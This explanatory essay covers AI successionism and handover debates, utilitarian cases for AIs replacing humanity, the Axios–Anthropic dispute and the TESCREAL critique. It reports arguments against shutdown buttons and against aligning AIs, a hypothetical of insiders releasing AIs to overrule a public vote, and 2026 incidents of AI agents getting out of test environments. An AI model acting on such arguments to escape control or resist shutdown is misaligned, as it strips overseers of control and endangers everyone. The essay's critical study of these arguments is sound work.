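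Under a handover, people might live very well, but an AI would decide the world's direction. Yudkowsky proposed an early version in 2004, in which a machine would act on what people would want if they knew more. Scott Alexander has written that if a superintelligence were godlike in its intelligence and benevolence, we should tell it "Please arrange the universe as you see fit". Zhou (2026) quotes this line with dismay in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*. Connor Williams calls the view mainstream among effective altruists. The writer Ruxandra Teslo has estimated that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it, though she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she published the estimate.

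Support for handover can also be grudging. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a man at a leading AI company who expects a benevolent AI to rule us permanently. He told her he would prefer a different outcome, but that nobody could now stop superintelligence and everyone dying would be much worse. He might answer either yes or no to a survey question about whether he favoured handover.

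Elon Musk's statements show how easily these positions can be mixed. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this to mean Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But Musk has also said that superintelligence will leave us "like pet Labradors", which describes a handover, and he funds brain implants to help people keep up.

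### What successionists say

In a May 2026 Vox article that Torres quotes, Sigal Samuel defines successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir". Because they believe AIs could become our moral superiors, they think it is wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world even if we went extinct as a result. This definition covers both handover and replacement, so it fits the people Samuel was describing but not the man Teslo met.

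The most eminent successionist is Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for work on reinforcement learning. Sutton says that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it, even though the machines may "displace us from existence", according to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*. He compared AIs to children in an interview for a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, and asked whether any parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the interviewer asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping us out, he replied, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

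Moravec had made the same comparison in 1988. Sutton's button adds to it, because most parents would be horrified by such a button. But parents can't choose what their child will want, and the police will try to stop a grown child who sets out to kill people. Developers do choose, however clumsily, what they train an AI to want, and they can copy the result a million times, so they need a way to stop it more than any parent does.

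Sutton has also put his view more cautiously, saying he could accept human extinction if our survival really did stand in the way of a better universe. Dan Hendrycks quotes the remark in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay for AI Frontiers. Many utilitarians would agree with Sutton's conditional claim. Whether to act on it depends on who decides that our survival is such an obstacle, and Sutton seems much less worried about this than one would expect when a mistake would be permanent.

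Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm and held a symposium on the subject in June 2025, wants people to work out what would count as a "worthy successor", a posthuman intelligence so capable and valuable that we would gladly let it determine the future of life. He has written that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on Earth, and imagines minds above man "as man is above rodents". One sympathetic reader on LessWrong thinks Faggella is asking what kind of process should shape the future, and that the answer needn't exclude people. The rodent comparison does little to support his case, because rats have gained very little from living alongside a more intelligent species and nobody thinks they should be pleased about it.

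Effective accelerationists, such as Guillaume Verdon, add that the universe favours intelligence and growth. Like Sutton, they rely heavily on the claim that succession is inevitable. Even if it is, that doesn't make it good or give us a reason to hurry it, just as the inevitability of death doesn't make death good or worth hastening.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit quotes Faggella's posts and suggests a psychological reason for the view's appeal. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could destroy us, but also want to think well of themselves. Successionism relieves this tension by letting them see the catastrophe as an achievement. A commenter objected that someone could explain away belief in AI risk in much the same way. The objection is right, because the reason an idea spreads doesn't show whether it is true.

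Kulveit also argues against the view itself. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would require force or trickery. If humanity ever wants to hand over the future, it could first become much wiser, individually and collectively, and then decide. Successionists often defend the modest claim that some succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had shown that the kind we are likely to get would be good.

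### The argument from wellbeing

Neither Sutton nor Faggella depends on adding up happiness. Total utilitarians can reach the same conclusion by a separate argument, and it is harder to dismiss:

1. AI systems could be conscious.
2. If they are, their wellbeing counts as much as an equal amount of human wellbeing.
3. AIs could have far more wellbeing than people could get from the same resources.
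4. The best future is the one with the largest total of wellbeing.
5. So the best future gives the resources to AIs, even if no people are left.

Nobody knows whether AIs could be conscious. David Pearce thinks digital computers never could be, in which case they would have no wellbeing to count. Hendrycks reports early evidence that AI models behave as if they feel pleasure and pain, but no proof that they do. What models say about their own feelings is weak evidence, because they learned to talk about feelings from human writing. Some developers also instruct their models to deny being conscious, while chatbots that claim to be conscious tend to win users' sympathy. The philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes consciousness from sentience and agency, which usually occur together in animals but may not in AI. A machine could plan well without feeling anything. It could also have experiences that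 were neither pleasant nor unpleasant, which would add nothing to total wellbeing.

**Would AIs' wellbeing count equally?** MacAskill's working definition of effective altruism counts everyone's wellbeing equally, and the Transhumanist Declaration includes artificial intellects among those whose wellbeing it advocates. Peter Singer has said that a sentient AI would need a moral status at least like that of animals, and perhaps closer to that of most humans. People with a special concern for humans reject the premise that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. They may think we owe more to our own species, as parents owe more to their own children.

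A mild preference for humans isn't enough to block the conclusion. If AIs can turn the same resources into a thousand times as much wellbeing, counting human wellbeing ten times still leaves the AIs ahead by a factor of 100. The preference has to work more like a duty that holds however much pleasure others would gain if it were broken. Most parents think of their children this way. Critics call the same attitude towards a species a prejudice, comparable to racism, but someone can refuse to sacrifice humanity and still think it very wrong to make a conscious machine suffer.

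Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom think AIs could have far more pleasure than humans. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* calls such machines "super-beneficiaries". Philosophers call a being like this a "utility monster", because it gets so much pleasure from resources that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. AIs might be far more numerous than people and enjoy more pleasure per watt. But they might also suffer, and if suffering were as likely and as intense as bliss, the expected gain would be zero. An AI that took over because its makers had failed to align it would probably pursue some goal other than anyone's happiness. So even someone who wants happy AIs to inherit the universe has to solve alignment first, which Samuel's successionists think we shouldn't attempt.

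People with a person-affecting view deny that total wellbeing is what matters. If we never build the blissful AIs, nobody misses out, whereas replacement would kill people who exist. This view protects us less than it seems to, because it doesn't favor any species, and once conscious AIs exist, their interests count too. Switching from total to average wellbeing doesn't protect us either, since removing the less happy humans would raise the average. People who believe in rights have a firmer objection. They can grant that the total would be larger and still deny that anyone may kill eight billion people to get it.

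### Why even a utilitarian might wait

A utilitarian who maximises expected value could favour replacing humanity with AIs even while doubting that AIs are conscious. If a future full of happy AIs would be worth a thousand times as much as a human one, a 1% chance that they are conscious gives replacement ten times the expected value. But we could wait, find out whether AIs are conscious, and let them take over only if they are.

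Suppose a human future is worth 1, a future of conscious, happy AIs is worth 1,000, and a future of unconscious AIs is worth nothing. The table leaves out the loss from the delay itself, which is tiny if the future lasts for millions of years. The last column shows how likely people must be to refuse forever before waiting stops being the better choice.

| Chance that AIs would be conscious | Value of replacing people now | Value of finding out first | Chance of permanent refusal that cancels the advantage |
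|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.99 | 9.9% |
| 10% | 100 | 100.9 | 0.9% |
| 50% | 500 | 500.5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 900 | 900.1 | 0.01% |

Waiting is the better option in every row, but only slightly, because the human future matters very little under these assumptions. If there is an even chance that AIs would be conscious, a strict total utilitarian should replace people now unless at least 99.9% sure that people would later agree to be replaced. Few voters would agree to that, so a strict total utilitarian is unlikely to be sure enough to wait.

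Sharing resources with AIs looks better. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and people keep 0.01%. In the example, this lowers the value of the AI future from 1,000 to about 999.9. Anyone with any doubt about total utilitarianism should willingly accept that loss to keep humanity alive, and 0.01% of a galaxy would make everyone now living extremely rich. But people would depend on the AIs to keep the bargain.

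### Hendrycks's charge

Hendrycks thinks this kind of reasoning is already a danger. In a September 2026 essay for AI Frontiers, he argues that a large share of the people developing AI are total utilitarians or lean that way. He accepts that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but fears they would risk it. He imagines the public voting to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive the universe of an enormous amount of happiness might secretly release AIs able to overrule the vote.

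Hendrycks's best evidence about opinion comes from Critch, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AI will be morally superior to us, and another 5% because they believe it will be fitter to survive. These figures are alarming if even roughly right, but they are one researcher's estimates, and Hendrycks cites no survey to support them. They also cover AI professionals in general, and someone can expect AIs to behave better than we do without being a utilitarian or having any connection to effective altruism.

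As further evidence, Hendrycks lists the marriages and shared houses that link Anthropic's leaders to the founders of effective altruism, and says effective altruists also hold the main alignment posts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Ideas could have spread through these ties, but the ties don't show that any particular person would accept replacing humanity with blissful machines. He also quotes Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, who wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover". As Hendrycks acknowledges, Davidson was comparing AI with a single human dictator, a much lower standard than humanity as a whole.

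His argument about vocabulary is stronger. Researchers at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. If AIs killed all humans and then lived happily throughout the cosmos, the hx-risk would have happened but the x-risk would not. Donors who give to reduce existential risk probably assume their money will help keep people alive, and they deserve to be told if a grant-maker means something else.

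Several effective altruists replied on their forum that Hendrycks's description didn't fit their movement, since it worries about human extinction almost obsessively. They argued that a utilitarian can want people to stay in control because AIs may have no wellbeing, or may be miserable. One complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, and pointed out that slave owners would have disliked them too. Another thought the essay at least set out the assumptions it was attacking, and that effective altruists should have answers ready.

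The slave-owner reply works against the claim that an unpopular conclusion must be false, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's practical worry. A few strict maximisers with access to a powerful model could still do something terrible because of a moral theory that hardly anyone else accepts.

Hendrycks proposes Eigenism, a theory that we should weight other people's wellbeing by how closely connected we are to them. This gives humans priority over strange new machines, but critics on the forum said it would also seem to excuse favouring one's own sex or nation. One reported that a table in the Eigenism paper gives the family dog about three-quarters as much weight as all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks denies that his theory supports racism.

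He also wants the US government to consider blocking utilitarians' influence inside AI companies once AI can do more of the research. That would mean judging employees by their moral philosophy, and utilitarians could stop mentioning theirs. Rules that prevent any small group from releasing a powerful model would guard against the same danger, and also against accelerationists and thieves.

### The Axios report

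By the autumn of 2026 the public argument had moved from whether AI should replace humanity to whether people would hand over to it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said at Harvard in October that the AI industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would take over from people as the driving force in society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people in the industry share an intuition that this is inevitable, not an opinion that it is good. OpenAI published the lecture as an essay on 18 November.

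A week later Axios reported that the two opinions were merging at Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, people familiar with the company's internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems if it can do so safely. Supporters argued by analogy that it makes sense for people to drive less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman had recently spoken against any such handover without naming Anthropic.

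The report also attributed a version of the view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the basis of his public remarks:

- In February 2026 he said that people would want to hand decisions to AI where lives and safety were at stake.
- That month he also said democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first.
- In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific projects and give orders to human researchers.
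- In an essay the same year he described a possible economy in which AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people.

Only the last of these comes close to government by AI, and he offered it as one possibility, with the AIs' judgements perhaps "derived from human values". Axios itself noted that he had said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. It also cited an old company slide that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". It quoted a spokesperson as saying that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

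Amodei answered the same day. He wrote that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He thought the report had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He argued that even if an autocracy made faster decisions, that would be no reason to give up self-determination. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different, which he called "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads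 AI at Microsoft, agreed with him.

Axios stood by its report. A spokesperson told Castro that the report spoke for itself and had covered Anthropic's response at length. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks, though he pointed to essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight.

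The denial and the report can both be accurate, because Amodei spoke for himself and the anonymous sources were describing some of his staff. "Free will" was a poor phrase for what was at stake, since none of the quoted remarks proposed controlling anyone's choices or letting humanity die out. Amodei's rivals had a commercial reason to encourage the story, and he had one to deny it in the week after Anthropic's shares began trading.

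Mowshowitz checked the denial against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. Williams (2026) rejects it in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug but less clear for an AI that runs much of the economy or designs its own successor. Amodei himself warned that AIs building new generations of AI with too little supervision could advance faster than people could control them. Anthropic said Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September. People could keep all their current formal powers and still no longer understand what they were approving.

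*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz 2026) argues that most AI companies know that people don't want a handover but have no better plan. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, has suggested using aligned AIs to monitor the others and keep dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz thinks that would require a limit on the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Mowshowitz considers every alternative to handover worse, except not building superintelligence.

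## 2023 to 2026: Whether the two movements are one

Many of the people who argue over whether AI should inherit the future have belonged to both movements. Some critics think this is because transhumanism and effective altruism are part of one project, which they call TESCREAL.

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while drafting a paper on the ideas behind the race to build AGI. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmism, the least familiar of these, is the hope that our posthuman descendants will spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Its best-known modern advocate is Ben Goertzel. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence*, a conversation between Gebru and Torres, Torres said that people like Nick Bostrom fitted so many of the labels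 that listing them every time had become unmanageable.

Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), they drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and their funders, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. They traced the goal of building AGI back through transhumanism to the Anglo-American eugenics movement.

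A year earlier, Gleiberman had called effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argued that effective altruism's leaders and funders used respectable work on global poverty to bring transhumanist aims into charity and public policy.

These arguments contain five separate claims, and it is possible to accept some and reject the others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
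|---|---|
| The movements share people and institutions | Most members of one have nothing to do with the other |
| They share doctrines | Many members hold one set of beliefs and reject the other |
| They descend from eugenics | They arose independently, or dropped the old attitudes |
| Effective altruism is a disguise for transhumanism | Its founders changed their minds in public, and spend heavily on causes of no use to transhumanists |
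| Their ideas drive the race to build AGI | People who don't hold the ideas are racing too |

### Shared people and institutions

Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and helped found longtermism, and his Future of Humanity Institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Yudkowsky was on the Extropians' email list before he founded the rationalist community, where many effective altruists first read about AI. Gebru adds that members of the groups attend one another's conferences. She recalls an acquaintance describing an effective altruism conference held more than ten years earlier, where Peter Thiel gave the keynote and told people to work on AI.

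Some leading effective altruists are also transhumanists, but leaders are a poor guide to the membership as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 effective altruists are also transhumanists, and that these 100 include 20 of the movement's 50 best-known people. Transhumanists would then make up 40% of the best-known effective altruists but 1% of all effective altruists. A critic who read only the best-known people would greatly overestimate how common transhumanism is in the movement.

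Gleiberman concedes in a footnote that effective altruists hold diverse views, and uses the movement's name for the view she considers predominant. The 2024 survey of members suggests that she misidentified the predominant view. On average, respondents would have given 61% of the movement's resources to helping people and animals in the near term.

No survey establishes how many people belong to both movements. The World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in the 2000s, before effective altruism had a name. Effective altruists have answered many survey questions about how much priority AI should get, but their answers don't show which of them are transhumanists, since someone who ranks AI first may want to become posthuman or may only want their children to survive. To measure the overlap well, researchers would need to ask both groups the same questions about enhancement, AI and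 membership.

Counts of published work can help a little in judging whether the two movements are one. Harris (2022), in *The History of AI Rights Research*, searched the text of 270 academic publications on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, a subject that interests people in both movements. Transhumanism came up in 15 of them (5.6%) and effective altruism in seven (2.6%). By comparison, *Star Trek* came up in 23, and *Real Humans*, a Swedish television drama about androids, in seven.

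Nearly all academics who wrote about AI rights did so without naming either movement. Counts of mentions are less informative about influence. Lawrence Solum's much-cited 1992 essay on legal personhood for AI, for example, drew on Moravec and Kurzweil. A search for "transhumanism" misses that kind of influence unless the author uses the word. Nobody writing before 2011 could have mentioned effective altruism by name.

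The counts also can't show whether the two movements go together. If the terms were unrelated, the expected number of publications containing both would be

15 × 7 / 270 ≈ 0.4

Even two such publications would therefore be more than expected by chance. But a publication can mention a movement without endorsing it, and Harris didn't check the hits by hand. For example, the search would count Gebru and Torres's own paper as a hit for both movements.

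### Shared doctrines

The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepts more of the TESCREAL thesis than the title suggests. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it kills people, but both assume that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon get very strange, and that intelligences descended from us should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The acronym can help outsiders, who are as unfamiliar with Silicon Valley's arguments about AI as the peasant is with elections, see what the two sides share.

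*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who believes one of the seven TESCREAL ideas as believing the rest. Plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to live for a thousand years, and a large enough danger to people alive today would justify that worry without transhumanism. Other effective altruists accept neither longtermism nor its moral premise that creating happy people is good.

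Gebru partly agrees, but says that the last four letters of TESCREAL, R, E, A and L, stand for views that do "not have to be transhumanist". She thinks the groups share a utilitarian habit of maximising something. Torres replies that utilitarianism has influenced all of them, but that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. If both are right, no single doctrine unites the groups.

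In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) criticises a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. This smaller bundle might be easier to defend. Its parts are beliefs rather than communities, so the criticism doesn't cover someone who gives a tenth of their income to buy bed nets just because they belong to the effective altruism movement. Grba also says that effective altruism isn't monolithic.

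Gleiberman has some of the best evidence that people who work on AI risk tend to hold both movements' beliefs. In 2018 Nate Soares wrote that if humanity never built AGI and never realised its potential, the tragedy would be comparable to AGI wiping us out. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be "a huge tragedy" if nobody ever developed machine intelligence. Most people who fear AI would be relieved if nobody built it. Yet Soares now campaigns for a worldwide ban, so a shared hope for the distant future is a poor guide to what someone wants governments to do now.

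Torres, a former longtermist, thinks the doctrines are dangerous as well as strange. Torres left longtermism partly because of reading about utopian movements that turned violent. Many had combined a vision of paradise with the belief that good ends justify harsh means, and Torres saw the same combination in longtermism. Bostrom once described the worst disasters of the twentieth century as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres asks whether there is anything longtermists would refuse to do to secure a large enough benefit.

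Brennan answers that Torres has mistaken thought experiments for plans. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to suffer 50 years of torture than for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Moral philosophers often discuss repugnant cases like this to find where their principles and intuitions conflict, and this one could never happen. In more realistic cases, effective altruists usually don't follow such reasoning to its conclusion. 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs, and philosophers in the movement mostly treat Pascal's Mugging as a paradox to solve.

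That is reassuring about most members, but Brennan also admits that few effective altruists can give a principled reason for where they stop following an argument. Unlike other people who enjoy moral philosophy, they act on some of its conclusions, and they talk about "getting off the crazy train" when an argument becomes too wild. Brennan offers one good reason to get off before atrocity, which is that anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake. That is an excellent rule for individuals, but it is harder to apply to a company deciding how much risk of extinction to impose on everybody else, because that decision can look like ordinary business.

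Brennan thinks the quarrel over priorities is mostly about facts. A longtermist who considered only Toby Ord's one-in-a-thousand estimate of the existential risk from climate change should seriously consider banning aeroplanes for a while. Longtermists think AI is more dangerous, so they don't campaign for a ban. Someone who shared their philosophy but disagreed with them about AI could work on the climate instead.

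Brennan also accuses Torres in turn of utopianism, because Torres has written that we should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and has called for an end to economic growth. For most of history, about half of all children died before age 15, whereas 96% now survive. Many disabled people and premature babies depend on machines to stay alive. Brennan allows that Torres may have been exaggerating. The criticism is fair if Torres meant it literally, but it doesn't show how much transhumanists and effective altruists have in common.

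### The eugenics charge

Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Gebru and Torres distinguish two waves of eugenics. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century. Eugenicists tried to control who had children, so any change would take generations. The second wave followed the arrival of genetic engineering. Its advocates hoped to improve people within one generation and promised to leave the choice to individuals. Gebru and Torres place modern transhumanism in this second wave. If "eugenics" just means trying to improve human genes, they are right, and choosing embryos for intelligence is a clear example.

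The more damaging accusation is that the old prejudices survived along with the old goal. A digest of the paper by Globaia lists much of the evidence:

- In 1996, leading figures on the Extropians' email list ranked races by intelligence, while other members worried that journalists would call transhumanists racists and neo-Nazis.
- Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will have more children than intelligent ones. He added that other developments would probably make the issue irrelevant long before it had any effect.
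- Well-known rationalists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, whose claims about race and IQ many scientists reject.
- The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a way of scoring people by their likely value to the long-term future. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, reported that people earned points only for an IQ above 120 and that a normal IQ of 100 lost them points.

The scoring system is the most relevant of these to effective altruism, because an official body of the movement devised it. It also gave the highest scores to people working on AI and low scores to people working on poverty or the climate. It is a bad sign when a movement that counts everyone's wellbeing equally starts deducting points for average intelligence, even though many employers test for ability and guessing how useful someone will be to a project is different from deciding how much their life is worth.

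The movements' links to eugenics are less direct than the charge requires. Max More's circle coined "transhumanism" without knowing that Huxley had used the word. Effective altruism also draws on Peter Singer's essay on refugees from East Bengal, which has nothing to do with eugenics. Torres points out that Singer also defended infanticide for some disabled babies. Disability activists have good reason to be angry about that, but Singer argued from a view about suffering and personhood, not from a wish to improve the population's genes.

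Even a direct line of descent would prove little by itself. Galton also invented regression, and using it doesn't make a malaria trial racist. *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same kind of argument against the critics, tracing their talk of millenarianism to Christian theology of the early and mid-twentieth century. That ancestry doesn't make the critics wrong either. The criticism should rest on whether people hold the attitudes now, and the emails and the scoring system are better evidence on that question than Huxley's presidency.

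James Hughes objects to the history for a different reason. In a 2023 essay, he and the researcher Eli Sennesh accepted some of the criticisms of these philosophies and of the billionaires who like them, but argued that Gebru and Torres had ignored each philosophy's progressive wing. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal, whom transhumanists claim as forerunners, were both Marxists. Hughes himself wants governments to make enhancement safe and available to everyone, an unlikely aim for someone trying to preserve a genetic elite. In Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025), he and Sennesh still argued against the acronym and discussed what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

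Hughes is a good counterexample to the idea that transhumanism has to be right-wing. His example is a weaker answer to critics who ask which transhumanists have the money, because Thiel and Elon Musk have far more influence over AI than any socialist transhumanist.

Two works from 2026 extend the critique from the movements to the field of AI. Quinn (2026), in *Disabling Intelligences*, recommends a book of the same name that describes AI systems as discriminatory and rooted in eugenics. Much of that criticism could also apply to an ordinary hiring program made by people unfamiliar with longtermism.

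*Whose Safety* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) draws on Gebru and Torres's history and argues that AI safety researchers neglect racism because of where their field came from. Silva and Oduro used a language model to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The share of safety papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Of 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of papers on AI ethics.

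Part of this gap follows from the definitions. The model had to put each paper in one category, and the instructions placed discrimination under ethics and loss of control under safety. A paper about a racist language model would usually have counted as ethics whoever wrote it. A better comparison is with the rest of machine learning. The eight papers are about 0.4% of the safety total, and the 254 papers that focused on race are about the same share of the whole collection. More than half of those 254 came from three small ethics conferences. So researchers with no link to either movement mostly neglected race too, which makes inherited eugenics a weak explanation for why so few safety papers focused on it. Silva has still found a real gap. For instance, most AI companies don't include racial discrimination among the dangers that would make them stop.

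### The Trojan horse

Gleiberman thinks transhumanists made their project respectable in stages. They first presented it as humanitarian, promising that AI and cures for ageing would save more lives than ordinary charity. They then found that warning about the same technologies worked better. By admitting the dangers themselves, they protected the project from critics, a technique Gleiberman calls inoculation. In the last stage, effective altruism attracted people who wanted to help the distant poor, then persuaded them that people in the distant future needed help even more.

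Good documents support the early part of this story, including Hughes's 2002 advice to transhumanists and the Singularity Institute's appeal to donors that year. They show that some transhumanists wanted mainstream support and used the language of charity to get it, but not that William MacAskill, Toby Ord or Holden Karnofsky did the same. Gleiberman cites only another study of her own for the crucial claim that global poverty was "merely a stepping stone".

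These founders' public actions fit a change of mind much better than a secret plan. Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute at length in 2012, then explained in 2016 why he had changed his mind. Someone carrying out a secret plan would be unlikely to spend years arguing against it. The spending also points away from a secret plan, since global health received around $1.6 billion in public grants between 2012 and 2022, a large sum to spend on hiding another aim.

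Gleiberman identifies grants that a transhumanist would welcome. Open Philanthropy gave $8.3 million for Irina Conboy's research on ageing and $3 million to Ed Boyden's laboratory, which maps brains. Its partner Good Ventures committed $24 million to the Arc Institute, which does biomedical research. These grants total about $35 million, out of the $8 billion or more that Open Philanthropy and its successor have directed to all causes since 2014. Research on ageing and the brain also helps people with dementia, so even these grants needn't have had a transhumanist purpose.

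A milder version of the complaint is harder to answer. Newcomers often meet effective altruism through its support for malaria bed nets, while its most involved members care more about AI. Some of Torres's evidence for a plan is that the movement fundraises, courts influential people and avoids needless controversy. Brennan replies that all social movements do this. That is true, but a donor who joins because of malaria and later supports AI work ought to learn early what the organisers care about most. 80,000 Hours dealt with this by openly announcing its focus on AGI.

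The idea of inoculation also makes the theory hard to test, because an effective altruist's enthusiasm for AI counts as evidence of transhumanism and their fear of it counts as part of the strategy. A call to stop building AI altogether should count against the theory, since someone who wanted superintelligence built would be unlikely to make it. Gleiberman wrote in 2023 that effective altruists regarded halting as wrong-headed, and some still do, but Yudkowsky and Soares have since campaigned for a ban.

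### Whether these ideas caused the race

Gebru and Torres chose the subject because of AGI, and their evidence on AGI is strong. Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" and co-edited the first book on it. People who were afraid of AGI helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now racing to build it. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. In 2023 Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Effective altruists supplied money and staff to OpenAI and Anthropic.

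Gebru sees a repeating pattern in which people alarmed by one AI developer start another. Musk invested in DeepMind, became alarmed when Google bought it, and co-founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff then became alarmed and founded Anthropic. In 2023 Musk signed the letter calling for a pause and started another AI company. The founders all said the world needed a safer developer, but every new company added a competitor. Founders can repeat this pattern without being transhumanists if they believe that AGI is coming and that they are more trustworthy than whoever else might build it.

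The sources differ in how strongly they attribute the race to these ideas. Jaiswal reports the paper's qualification that the ideologies drive the race, although not everyone who works on AGI subscribes to them. Torres makes a stronger claim in *TESCREAL*, a later reference article, saying that the race emerged to fulfil a "cosmic mission" of utopia.

The ambition to build human-level AI is older than either organised movement. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) trace it to the 1955 proposal by John McCarthy and others that gave the field its name. Gebru herself says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the work behind modern AI, spent decades outside the TESCREAL bundle. In her account, the race began when DeepMind and OpenAI used the two men's methods to pursue their own ambitions.

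Money is the obvious rival explanation. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as a term that companies such as OpenAI made "central to their marketing efforts." Microsoft and OpenAI at one point defined it in a contract as AI able to earn $100 billion in profits, a definition far removed from the transhumanist goal of paradise-engineering. Chinese companies are also building increasingly capable models, and few people would attribute that to ideas from the Extropians' email list.

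Without transhumanists and effective altruists, somebody would probably still have tried to build AGI once large neural networks started to work. The attempt would probably have come later, with different people in charge and less talk of extinction. A delay of a few years could matter a great deal if safety research needs the time. So the movements bear much of the responsibility for how the race began, even if competition and profit would now keep it going without them.

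Gleiberman uses the roboticist Pieter Abbeel to argue that funding AI safety research can speed up AI development. In 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded Abbeel and a colleague $1.1 million for safety research. He also co-founded Covariant, which makes robots that do the work of warehouse staff. The grant didn't pay for the robots, and a researcher can do both kinds of work. But a funder that wants safer AI has to consider what else its researchers will build with the skills it pays them to develop.

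Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on this history. They think developers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list the uses it has to be safe for. They want researchers to build well-defined systems for particular jobs instead. An engineer can test a bridge for known loads, but a machine that might write a poem, run a laboratory or hack a website has no equivalent. Companies reply that they can test general systems for specific dangers and add safeguards. That reply looks weaker after the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents got out of their test environments, than it did when the paper came out, and many of the effective altruists whom Gebru and Torres criticise would agree.
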